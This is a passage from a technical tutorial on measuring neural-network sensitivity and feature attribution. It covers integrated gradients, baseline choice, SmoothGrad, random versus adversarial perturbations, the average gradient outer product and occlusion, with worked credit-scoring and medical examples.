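| Debt | Income 0 | Income 0.5 | Income 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Raising income from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.18 to the probability for an applicant without debt and 0.29 for one with the maximum debt. A profile shows the shape of a feature's effect and whether that shape depends on the other features. With 20 features, 100 values for each and six settings of the others, computing the profiles takes 12,000 runs instead of 10^20.

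The weakness of this method is that the fixed values can describe an unrealistic applicant. If home ownership is coded as 1 or 0 and 60 percent of applicants own a home, the mean is 0.6, a value no applicant has. Quantiles can also produce unrealistic combinations, since applicants with low incomes may tend to have many missed payments, but a profile at the 20th percentile combines a low income with few missed payments. An input with 20 features all at their minimum probably doesn't resemble any real applicant.

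Pizarroso and colleagues describe a modification that Beck proposed in 2018 to avoid such unlikely combinations. A clustering program groups similar training patterns, and the analyst varies one feature while holding the others at the centre of each group. One centre might represent young renters with small savings, another retired homeowners. These starting points are more plausible, but each is still an average, and the result depends on the number of groups. Sweeping income across its whole range also gives the young renter the income of the richest applicant. Goh's averaged curves, which a later section describes, keep each pattern's own values for the other features but also sweep one feature across its whole range.

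### Off-data inputs

An off-data input is one unlike anything in the training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. An analyst can easily create such inputs by changing one feature and leaving related features unchanged.

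The network will still produce an output for them, but training puts little constraint on what it is. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training patterns, so two networks that agree on all of those patterns have the same error, however much they disagree elsewhere. Suppose that in a lender's data income and savings always happen to be equal. The four scores below then give identical predictions for every real applicant, but not for someone with income 1 and no savings:

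| Score | Probability at (0.5, 0.5) | Probability at (1, 1) | Probability at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4·income + 2·savings − 3 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| 6·income − 3 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 6·savings − 3 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 10·income − 4·savings − 3 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.999 |

The data give no reason to prefer any of these four networks. The starting weights and the training procedure determine which one the lender gets. Even at a real applicant, the networks have different sensitivities to income, because raising income alone immediately moves the input outside the data. The next section discusses this problem, which concerns the direction of the change.

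Real features are rarely related so exactly, but strong correlation has a similar effect. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, demonstrated this with simulated data for which they knew the correct answer. The target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Hooker and Mentch trained networks with 20 hidden units on 50 data sets of 2,000 examples each, then shuffled one feature's values among the examples and recorded how much the network's error grew.

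When the features were independent, shuffling ranked their importance to the network correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, they ranked above features 3 to 5, although all five had the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. Shuffling had paired high values of one correlated feature with low values of the other, and the network's training data contained almost no such examples. Linear regression kept the correct ranking because the true relationship was linear, so the model remained accurate beyond the data.

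One remedy is to limit how far each pattern moves. Borgonovo and colleagues build on a design called accumulated local effects, which divides a feature's range into intervals and moves each pattern only to the two edges of its own interval. With ten equal intervals on a scale from 0 to 1, no pattern moves by more than 0.1. This makes unlikely combinations of feature values less common, but even a short move can produce one.

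Another remedy is to draw replacement values that fit the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues predict the feature from the rest, then add a prediction error taken from another pattern. In an example with two features correlated at 0.95, this kept the new points closer to the data, though some fell outside the possible range. Transforming the values to a normal distribution beforehand, and back afterwards, kept them within it. The new points are certain to follow the data's distribution only if the relationships among the features take the form of a Gaussian copula. For images, the replacements can come from a generative model, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the analyst must then check the validity of this additional model.

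### Sensitivity near the training data and away from it

Networks also tend to respond differently in the two places. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a 20-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained it 128 times and averaged the results. To compare inputs on and off the data, they measured along three kinds of closed curve through the space of images:

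- an ellipse in a random position, which almost certainly passes nowhere near a real digit
- an ellipse through three training images of different digits
- an ellipse through three training images of the same digit, whose blends look more like real digits

They sampled about a million points on each curve and measured the overall size of the gradients, which is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities of every class probability to every pixel. They also counted the number of times a hidden unit switched on or off.

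The overall sensitivity was uniform along the random ellipses. Along the ellipses through real digits, it dropped sharply near each training image and rose again between images, more so between different digits than between examples of the same digit. The number of switches followed the same pattern.

Part of the drop in the gradients could be due to saturation, since the network classified all its training images correctly and the gradients were those of the class probabilities. But softmax saturation cannot explain why there were also fewer switches, which occur in the hidden layers. The lower number of switches shows that the network's function had fewer bends near the training images.

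Later work connects these bends to the class boundary. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps. From about step 10,000, the borders between linear regions moved away from the training images and gathered around the class boundary. They also saw fewer borders near the data late in training in other image networks. These changes came long after the networks had fitted their training data, so a network trained for less time may not show them.

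In September 2026, Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, measured the same kind of change on medical data with 30 features describing cells from 569 breast masses. They joined pairs of held-out patterns by straight lines and counted the hidden units that switched along each line, before and after training. They used ten divisions of the data and five sets of starting weights for each. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the average changes were:

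| Ends of the line | Change in switches after training |
|---|---|
| Two malignant masses | −24.1% |
| Two benign masses | −22.5% |
| One malignant, one benign | +18.6% |
| Two random points unrelated to the data | −4.3% |

The directions for the real patterns were the same in all 50 combinations. In a network with a third hidden layer, the changes were largest in that layer, where switches fell by 48.5 percent between malignant masses and rose by 30.5 percent between the classes. Özkan and Hirsch used only one data set and counted changes of slope rather than measuring the size of the slopes. Still, like Novak's results, theirs suggest that a gradient measured deep inside a class is likely to hold over a longer distance than one measured on the way to another class.

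Evaluation points near the boundary therefore need closer spacing. Training patterns may also give low sensitivities because the network's output has become flat around them, and random points may give high sensitivities that would not occur in any real case.

### SmoothGrad: many points around one input

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad as an answer to the fluctuating gradients they had found. It adds random noise to every pixel of an image, computes the gradient at the noisy copy, repeats this n times and averages:

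```
smoothed gradient at x = (1/n) × sum over n copies of gradient at (x + noise)
```

The noise follows a bell curve. Smilkov and colleagues judged the resulting maps by eye and preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the difference between the highest and lowest pixel values. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

The ripple from the previous section, 0.01 × sin(1000x), typically changes a function's slope by about 7. If we average the slope over 50 copies of x, each with noise added at a level of 0.1, the ripple's upward and downward slopes mostly cancel and the typical error falls to about 1.

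Averaging the gradient over all possible noisy copies gives exactly the gradient of a smoother function, the network's average output over those copies. SmoothGrad therefore describes a smoothed version of the network. The smoothing helps if the ripples are accidents of training, but it hides information if the network relies on fine detail. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered bright pixels in an ordinary gradient map might accurately reflect what the network does. In a sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than ordinary ones, but a map can look better without being more accurate.

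The noisy copies can also be off-data inputs. Real photographs don't usually have independent noise of this size in every pixel, and some noisy values fall outside the valid pixel range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6 percent of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range values.

### Integrated gradients: points along a path

Noisy copies of an input do little to correct for saturation if they all lie on the same plateau. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature does, then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

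Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input meant to represent the absence of information, such as a black image. It measures the gradient at points along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the measurements, and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature:

```
contribution of feature k = (input k − baseline k) × average of do/dx_k along the line
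```

Take the income-and-savings classifier, sigmoid(4·x1 + 2·x2 − 3), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Along the line, both features rise together:

| Point on the line | Probability | Derivative for income | Derivative for savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.047 | 0.181 | 0.090 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.182 | 0.597 | 0.298 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.818 | 0.597 | 0.298 |
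| (1, 1) | 0.953 | 0.181 | 0.090 |

The average derivative over the whole line is 0.603 for income and 0.302 for savings. Both features change by 1, so these are also their contributions. They add up to 0.905, the full rise in the probability. The derivatives at (1, 1) add up to only 0.271, because the curve is flatter there than in the middle.

This property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, holds for any input and baseline. It also provides a check on the calculation, which can only sample the line at a limited number of points. Ten equal steps give a total of 0.903 in this example. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5 percent, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise using more steps if the contributions do not add up to the difference in output.

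A contribution is a feature's share of a large change from the baseline, so it does not replace a sensitivity. For an applicant at (1, 1), the derivative of 0.181 is still the right measure of the effect of a little more income.

The split also depends on the path. If income rises first and savings afterwards, income contributes 0.684 and savings 0.222. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line because, they argued, it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with the same role and the same values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies within a class of alternatives. Such conditions can justify the path, but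 they don't determine which baseline to use.

### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse the result. For the same classifier and the same applicant at (1, 1):

| Baseline (income, savings) | Rise in probability | From income | From savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.905 | 0.603 | 0.302 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.453 | 0.302 | 0.151 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.403 | 0.115 | 0.288 |
| (1, 0) | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |

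Income matters twice as much as savings when the baseline is an applicant who has neither, but savings matter more when the baseline is an applicant with a good income and no savings. All four rows are correct answers to different questions, so an explanation is incomplete without its baseline.

A feature that equals its baseline value always receives zero, as income does in the last row, and this can be badly misleading. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical network with an all-zero baseline. A patient with a blood sugar level of zero would be in mortal danger, but the method would attribute none of the network's prediction of high risk to blood sugar. Similarly, with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale receive zero when the method explains its classification.

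Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. For images, the 2020 article examines several alternatives to black. A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail but gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. The image farthest from the original in pixel values avoids giving zero credit to pixels that match the baseline, but it still contains much information about the original. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, and those pixels get too little credit.

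Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the analyst must still choose which collection to draw them from. If the baselines are noisy copies of the image, the gradients are measured at noisy copies too, as in SmoothGrad. Unlike SmoothGrad, integrated gradients multiplies each gradient, before averaging, by the difference between the pixel's values in the image and the baseline.

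The path from a baseline can also pass through inputs unlike the data. In the article's examples, the class output rises quickly as the image brightens from black and then levels off, so the largest gradients come from very dark images. The resulting map therefore depends heavily on how the network responds to images much darker than ordinary photographs.

For a refused applicant, a typical approved applicant is often a more useful baseline than a row of zeros. Suppose the refused applicant is at (0.25, 0.5), with an approval probability of 0.269, and the typical approved applicant is at (0.75, 0.75), with a probability of 0.818. Integrated gradients assigns 0.439 of the 0.549 shortfall to lower income and 0.110 to lower savings. Both points represent plausible applicants, and the lender can check whether its data contain applicants like those on the line between them.

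## Choosing the direction and size of the change

A perturbation has a direction (which features change, and in what proportions) and a size. Most measurements described so far changed one feature at a time. This gives each feature its own sensitivity value, but real inputs rarely differ in only one feature. The choice of direction can affect the result as much as the choice of evaluation point.

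### The directional derivative

A directional derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along a chosen direction. We can write the direction as a list v with one number for each feature, scaled so that the squares of the numbers add up to 1. Then:

```
directional derivative along v = sum over k of [ v_k × do/dx_k ]
                               = length of the gradient × cosine of the angle between v and the gradient
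```

Take the first credit classifier again, at income 0.5 and savings 0.5, where the derivatives of the approval probability are 1.0 and 0.5:

| Direction | v (income, savings) | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Income alone | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Savings alone | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Both up equally | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.061 |
| Towards another applicant at (0.8, 0.4) | (0.949, −0.316) | 0.791 |
| Along the gradient | (0.894, 0.447) | 1.118 |
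| At right angles to the gradient | (0.447, −0.894) | 0 |

The first two rows show the usual one-at-a-time sensitivities, which cover only two of infinitely many directions. The gradient gives the steepest direction.

The formula also shows that the single-feature derivatives determine the derivatives in all other directions. They are therefore enough to estimate the effect of a very small step in any direction. Larger steps require more information about the network, because some effects appear only when features change together.

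An analyst without access to the weights can estimate the derivative in any direction v by running the classifier twice, at x and at x + hv, no matter how many features change.

The steepest direction depends on the units. On the 0-to-1 scales, it changes income by two units for every unit of savings. With the dollar ranges used earlier ($200,000 for income and $50,000 for savings), that is $8 of income for every dollar of savings. If we measure both features in dollars instead, the steepest direction has 50 cents of income for every dollar of savings. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, sought a measure with better invariance properties and took one from information geometry, which measures distance by how much a probability distribution changes.

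### Groups of features

Some features cannot sensibly be changed alone. If a lender codes housing as two features, "rents" and "owns", switching only "owns" from 0 to 1 for a renter describes someone who does both. A sensible perturbation also switches "rents" from 1 to 0.

For images, the natural group is a patch of neighbouring pixels. Changing a whole patch at once is different from changing each pixel separately and averaging the responses. In their study of VGG-16, Miao and Matveev changed pixels one at a time, then pooled the results into 4-by-4 blocks to make the maps easier to read. Sixteen small responses of the same sign would produce a visible block, but responses of mixed sign could average to zero even though each pixel affects the output.

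### Why random directions are weak

Random noise seems a fair test of sensitivity because it favours no feature. With many features, however, it produces almost no response. The calculation has four steps:

1. Only the part of v that lies along the gradient affects the output, so the response is the length of the gradient times the cosine c.
2. A random direction has no preferred axis. We can therefore rotate the axes until the first one lies along the gradient, which makes c the first entry of v.
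3. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so c² averages 1/d.
4. When d is large, c follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The average absolute value of such a curve is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

The average size of the response, as a fraction of the steepest one, is therefore about

**√(2/(πd)).**

| Input | Features (d) | Average random response |
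|---|---|---|
| Credit-card customer | 23 | 17% of the steepest |
| Colour image, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.4% |
| Image with 10,000 values | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.2% |

Trying more random directions helps very little. With 10,000 features, a response even 5 percent as large as the one in the steepest direction is five standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one random direction in a million produces a response that large.

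On average, changing a single feature affects the output no more strongly than moving the same small distance in a random direction. The squared single-feature derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, so their mean is that square divided by the number of features, the same as for random directions. But the effects of single features can be very unequal. If a network relies on 3 of its 23 features, changing features one at a time will find those three, while random directions mix them with the other 20.

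### Random noise and chosen changes

This calculation largely explains why an image classifier can withstand heavy random noise yet give a different answer after a tiny change chosen to mislead it, known as an adversarial perturbation. This finding puzzled researchers in the 2010s. If the class boundary is nearly flat, a random step must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest possible step to cross it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) put this ratio at 15 or more for a linear classifier with 2,500 features.

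Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to an intermediate case, in which one draws m random directions and then picks the worst combination of them. The step needed is about √(d/m) times the shortest one. If m is 1 percent of d, a step 10 times the shortest is enough, so a change can be mostly random and still be dangerous. They tested the formula on four trained image networks with 1,000 test images each, and the average measured lengths were within 10 percent of the prediction.

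The most direct comparison comes from Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split three image collections into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a separate network on each pair. For every correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the network's error rose fastest, tried 256 step lengths along it, and recorded the shortest that changed the class. They then took each image for which some step had worked and applied 2,000 random perturbations at up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that length. They also tested two ready-made networks that sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The results on test images, with medians over the pairs for the first three collections, were:

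| | CIFAR-10 (objects) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | GTSRB (road signs) | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,072 | 784 | 2,700 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Changed class along the chosen direction | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of these, changed by random noise 2 times as long | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | – | – |
| 5 times as long | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | – | – |
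| 10 times as long | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

These figures make random noise look more effective than it is, because an image counted as changed if any one of the 2,000 attempts succeeded. At ten times the length, 4 percent of the attempts succeeded for one picture of a cat and 0.2 percent for one picture of an aeroplane.

The rates at ten times the length are nevertheless higher than would be possible with a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, a random step of that size typically moves an image only 0.18 of the recorded distance towards or away from the boundary (10 divided by √3,072), and the largest movement towards it in 2,000 such steps is about 0.6. Yet two in five images changed class, probably because Sutton and colleagues searched along only one direction per image, so the boundary was closer to many images than they recorded. Curvature of the boundary may also contribute.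 If the recorded distances are too long, the true gap between random and worst-case changes is larger than the table suggests.

The gradient shows how steep the function can be much better than a noise test does. But it is a poor guide to ordinary variation, such as sensor noise or a change of lighting, because there is no reason to expect such variation to follow the gradient direction. Moving along the gradient also usually produces an input unlike the real data, because it changes thousands of pixels in a pattern that no camera would produce.

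### Directions taken from the data

A compromise is to use directions in which real inputs differ. The analyst can subtract one real pattern from another, or draw random directions with the same covariance as the data, meaning that each feature varies as much as it does in the data and related features tend to move together. If the gradient is g and the covariance matrix is Σ, the typical (root-mean-square) response to such a random change is

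**√(gᵀΣg).**

In the credit example, one standard deviation is 0.2 for both income and savings. If the two are uncorrelated, a typical change in them moves the approval probability by 0.22. If their correlation is 0.8, a typical change moves it by 0.29, because income and savings usually rise together and both raise the probability. If their correlation is −0.8, a typical change moves it by 0.13.

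Daniel (2024) compared such directions in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The experiment changed internal values halfway through the network rather than inputs, but the choice of direction raises the same issues. Directions matched to the covariance of real internal values changed the model's next-word probabilities much more than uniformly random directions did. Differences between two real sets of values had only slightly more effect than the covariance-matched directions. So most of the extra effect came from the spread and correlation of the internal values, which are easy to estimate.

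Daniel also found a flaw in an earlier comparison, which had moved from the starting point towards another real point. Moving this way removes part of the starting point, which accounted for much of the effect. Using the difference between two other real points as the direction avoids this.

### Correlated features

Suppose a medical network's score for diabetes falls by 0.06 for each extra centimetre of height and rises by 0.08 for each extra kilogram of weight. Among the patients, people who are 1 centimetre taller weigh 0.9 kilograms more on average. There are two ways to ask about 10 centimetres of height:

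| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Height +10 cm, weight fixed | −0.60 |
| Height +10 cm, weight +9 kg | −0.60 + 0.72 = +0.12 |

The sign of height's effect on the score depends on whether weight is held fixed. Increasing height at a fixed weight makes a patient slimmer and lowers the score, but taller patients in general get slightly higher scores because they are heavier.

Changing height alone shows how the network responds to the height it receives. Changing one feature at a time suits an auditor who wants to know whether the network uses that feature, or a patient who can lose weight while their height stays the same. However, large changes describe people who do not exist. Adding 40 centimetres to the height of someone who is 170 centimetres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, without changing their weight, describes a person over two metres tall and dangerously thin. Small changes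 reduce this problem, although even the derivative may depend on how the network extrapolates away from the data.

Changing both features keeps the inputs closer to those of real patients and shows how the network responds to realistic taller people, but the result no longer isolates the effect of height. Even a feature that the network ignores will appear to matter if it is correlated with one the network uses. The result also depends on which feature is changed first, with the other adjusted to match. If patients who are 10 kilograms heavier are on average 3 centimetres taller, starting with a 10-kilogram increase in weight gives 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62. Adding this to the 0.12 for height would count some of the same effect twice.

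A third option is to change height only among patients of similar weight. This avoids most of the impossible combinations but leaves little room for change when the features are closely related. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that shuffling a feature within such groups can greatly understate its importance. The shuffling measures roughly how much accuracy would drop if one removed the feature and retrained the model, and a retrained model can use the correlated feature instead. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) notes that, in the extreme case, two highly correlated features both get an importance of zero. An analyst might then discard both, although the network needs at least one of them.

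The choice does not always matter. On housing data, Borgonovo and colleagues found that a neural network's most important features were the same whether or not they restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations. Trying both takes little extra work. If the results differ, it seems best to report the correlated features as a group, because the data is not enough to fully separate their effects.

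### The average gradient outer product

Instead of choosing a direction in advance, an analyst can ask which direction has the largest effect across the data. The average gradient outer product is a matrix that answers this. For each pattern, multiply the gradient by itself to form a table of all the pairwise products of its entries, then average the tables:

**M = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]**

where f is the chosen output, ∇f its gradient, and E the average over patterns. The entry for features j and k is the average product of their derivatives. On the diagonal, this is a feature's average squared derivative. Off the diagonal, it is positive when the two derivatives usually have the same sign and negative when they usually have opposite signs.

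For any direction z of length 1, zᵀMz is the average squared directional derivative along z, because (∇f·z)² = zᵀ∇f ∇fᵀz at each pattern. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction that makes this average largest (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025, *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*). Each later eigenvector, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, gives the largest average among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

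Take a score that depends only on x1 + x2, such as (x1 + x2)². Both of its derivatives equal 2(x1 + x2). At three patterns where the sum is 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the gradients are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so every entry of M is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.67:

```
M = | 4.67  4.67 |      direction (0.707,  0.707): eigenvalue 9.33
    | 4.67  4.67 |      direction (0.707, −0.707): eigenvalue 0
```

Moving along the leading eigenvector raises both features together. The zero eigenvalue shows that raising one feature and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on the output at any of the three patterns. One-at-a-time sensitivities would show that the two features are equally important, but not that only their sum matters.

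Tansley and colleagues give a contrasting example, in which the output is the sum of the positive parts of x1 and x2. When all four combinations of signs are equally common, M has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. The eigenvalues are 0.75 for moving both features together and 0.25 for moving them in opposite directions, so neither direction can be ignored.

Engineers were already using these eigenvectors to simplify computationally demanding simulations. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) analyses how many gradients are needed and covers gradients estimated by finite differences, so the method does not require access to the weights. *xRFM* (2025), which presents a prediction method for tabular data, applies the matrix to tumour measurements. Two properties of the cell nuclei, the variability of their compactness and their concavity, had opposite signs in the leading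 eigenvector, so the model's output responded most when one rose and the other fell.

The full matrix is impractical for large images because 150,528 features give about 23 billion entries. In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) kept only the diagonal and used it as a map of important pixels. Katakam compared it with integrated gradients on 8-by-8 images in which a four-pixel shape determined the class, and scored each map by its overlap with the shape, where 1 is perfect and random maps score about 0.06. When the shape stayed in one place and multiplied the background brightness, the diagonal scored 0.34 and integrated gradients 0.05. When the shape moved and rotated from image to image, the diagonal scored 0.08 and integrated gradients 0.54, because the diagonal is an average over the data and cannot show where the shape is in any one image.

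The matrix also depends on the units in which the features are measured, and because it averages squares, it does not show whether moving along a direction raises or lowers the output. Its leading direction may combine features in a way that never occurs in the data. The matrix describes only the function from input to output. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that, in the setting it studies, networks with different hidden units can fit the target exactly and have identical matrices.

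### How far to move

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small step, but people usually care about noticeable changes. A common choice is to change each feature by one standard deviation, but this works poorly for some features. If 60 percent of applicants own a home, the standard deviation of ownership is 0.49, and a step of that size produces a value no applicant can have, so it is better to switch the value from 0 to 1. For a skewed feature such as savings, subtracting one standard deviation from a small value may give a negative number. Moving from one percentile of the data to another avoids this.

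Small steps can miss an effect entirely in a flat region, such as the one around income 1 and debt 0.5 in the income-and-debt network. Larger reductions in income give a different picture:

| Reduction in income | Approval probability | Change in score per unit of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.03 (derivative) |
| 0.05 | 0.709 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.705 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.686 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.79 |

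If 0.2 is one standard deviation, an ordinary difference in income lowers the probability by about 0.02, and a difference of two and a half standard deviations brings the applicant to the threshold. The response is not proportional to the step, so no single step size gives the right sensitivity. It is more practical to report the response for several step sizes, or the whole curve.

The average slope over a long step can hide a rise followed by a fall, and a longer step is more likely to end at a point unlike the real data. It helps to compare the step's length with the distance between real patterns. In the GPT-2 experiment, Daniel tried lengths from 0 to 101, and the average distance between two real sets of internal values was about 82. A length of 5 is therefore a small disturbance, while a length of 80 is about as large as replacing one input's values with another's.

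### Covering part of an image

Occlusion is a large grouped change. The analyst covers one patch of an image, runs the network again, and records the drop in the output:

```
effect of a patch = f(image) − f(image with the patch replaced)
```

Covering each part of the image in turn with the patch produces a map of how much each part affects the output. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 separate patches of 16 by 16, so the map takes 197 runs of the network, including one on the unaltered image. Changing each colour value separately would take about 150,000. Because the change is large, occlusion can detect evidence that a gradient misses when the output is saturated. It will still miss evidence that appears in two places, since covering one copy leaves the other visible.

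The network needs a value for every pixel, so a patch can only be removed by replacing its pixels with other values. For a linear score, the effect of the patch is the sum of each pixel's weight times the difference between its original value and its replacement. The result therefore depends on the choice of replacement, just as integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline. For example, a grey square on a black part of a brain scan may look like tissue.

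*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows how blacking out parts of an image can mislead. A vision transformer trained on brain scans correctly reported a tumour in the complete image, but switched to "healthy" when patches away from the tumour were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible. An occlusion map would therefore have wrongly marked those patches as evidence of a tumour. The error was systematic, because the network tended to classify masked images in general as healthy.

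Several remedies exist:

- **A less extreme colour.** Sridhar and colleagues replaced black with the average pixel value and found that such substitutions gave inconsistent results. In another set of medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found that the outcome changed with the replacement value and that there was no clear criterion for choosing one.
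- **Plausible contents.** One method described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* averages the output over many ways of filling the patch that fit the rest of the image. This brings back the problem of correlated features: if the surroundings make it obvious that the patch contains a dog's ear, every filling will contain an ear, and the measured effect will be close to zero.
- **Leaving the patch out.** A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as separate units, so it can run without some of them. In the examples in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers still classified images correctly after losing patches this way, while ResNet-50, which needs a complete grid of pixels, misclassified the masked versions.
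- **Correcting the output.** Sridhar and colleagues left the network alone and fitted a linear adjustment to its class scores, which often reduced the bias more than a transformer modified to ignore the masked patches.

The adjustment in the last remedy may cancel some of the real effect that occlusion is supposed to measure, because it learns to restore the class predicted for the complete image even in training examples where the masking removed the tumour itself. A linear adjustment of a few class scores has limited power to do this, but it would be sensible to check by masking a patch known to contain the evidence.

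### Deleting and replacing words

Even the smallest possible change to a text is large. A language classifier converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out that one can shrink an embedding to a quarter of its size but cannot put a quarter of a word into a sentence. So although a gradient with respect to the embedding is exact, it describes movement towards points that usually don't correspond to any word.

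The usual alternative is to remove or replace a word and compare the outputs. Take the review "The plot was not interesting". Deleting "not" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the change in the output is easy to interpret. Deleting "plot" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so part of the change may be due to the bad grammar. Deletion also shifts every later word. To avoid that, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps the word in place but blocks the rest of the model from using it.

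Another approach replaces the word with a special mask symbol. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that, unlike zeros or averages, the symbol removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. Sridhar and colleagues, however, include mask symbols among the replacements that can distort predictions. Which view is right probably depends on the model's training. Some language models are trained to fill in masked words, so they have processed the symbol millions of times, but the symbol is an unusual input for a model that was rarely or never trained on it.

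A language model can also suggest a replacement that fits the sentence. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) does this when training a sentiment classifier. It keeps a rewritten sentence only if the predicted label stays the same, because the aim is to vary the wording without changing the sentiment. In a sensitivity analysis, this rule would discard the replacements that change the label, and so miss the cases in which the words mattered. Without the rule, the result depends on what the language model suggests. Replacing "awful" with "terrible" will barely change the output, but replacing it with "wonderful" will probably reverse it.

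Testing every word of a long input takes many runs of the model. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, first ranks the pieces of the input by their estimated importance and then changes them cumulatively in at most 20 groups. It alters image pixels directly and replaces words with a neutral padding symbol. This takes at most 21 runs, but it measures each group's effect only after the earlier groups have been changed, so the results depend on the order of the changes.

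## Combining many measurements into a ranking of features

Horel and colleagues analysed 25,000 credit-card customers with 23 features each, which gives 575,000 sensitivities for a single output. To rank the features, an analyst has to reduce each feature's 25,000 sensitivities to one number. Different ways of doing this can produce different rankings.

### Five summaries of one feature

Write s_1 to s_n for the sensitivities of one output to one feature at n patterns. The usual summaries are:

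```
signed mean          m = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n
mean absolute value  a = (|s_1| + … + |s_n|) / n
root mean square     r = √( (s_1² + … + s_n²) / n )
maximum              largest of |s_1|, …, |s_n|
standard deviation   d = √( ((s_1 − m)² + … + (s_n − m)²) / n )
```

The signed mean is the rate at which the average output would change if the feature rose slightly in every pattern. For example, if the feature is income and the output is an approval probability, the signed mean predicts how a small pay rise for everyone would change the average probability. The mean absolute value measures how strongly the output responds to the feature at a typical pattern, whether the output rises or falls.

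The root mean square gives more weight to large sensitivities and is useful for judging the effect of measurement errors. If a feature contains small random errors with a typical size of 0.01, the typical error in the output is 0.01 × r. The maximum shows whether the feature has a strong effect at any pattern, and the standard deviation shows how much the effect varies between patterns.

Three invented features show how these summaries differ:

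| Sensitivities | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
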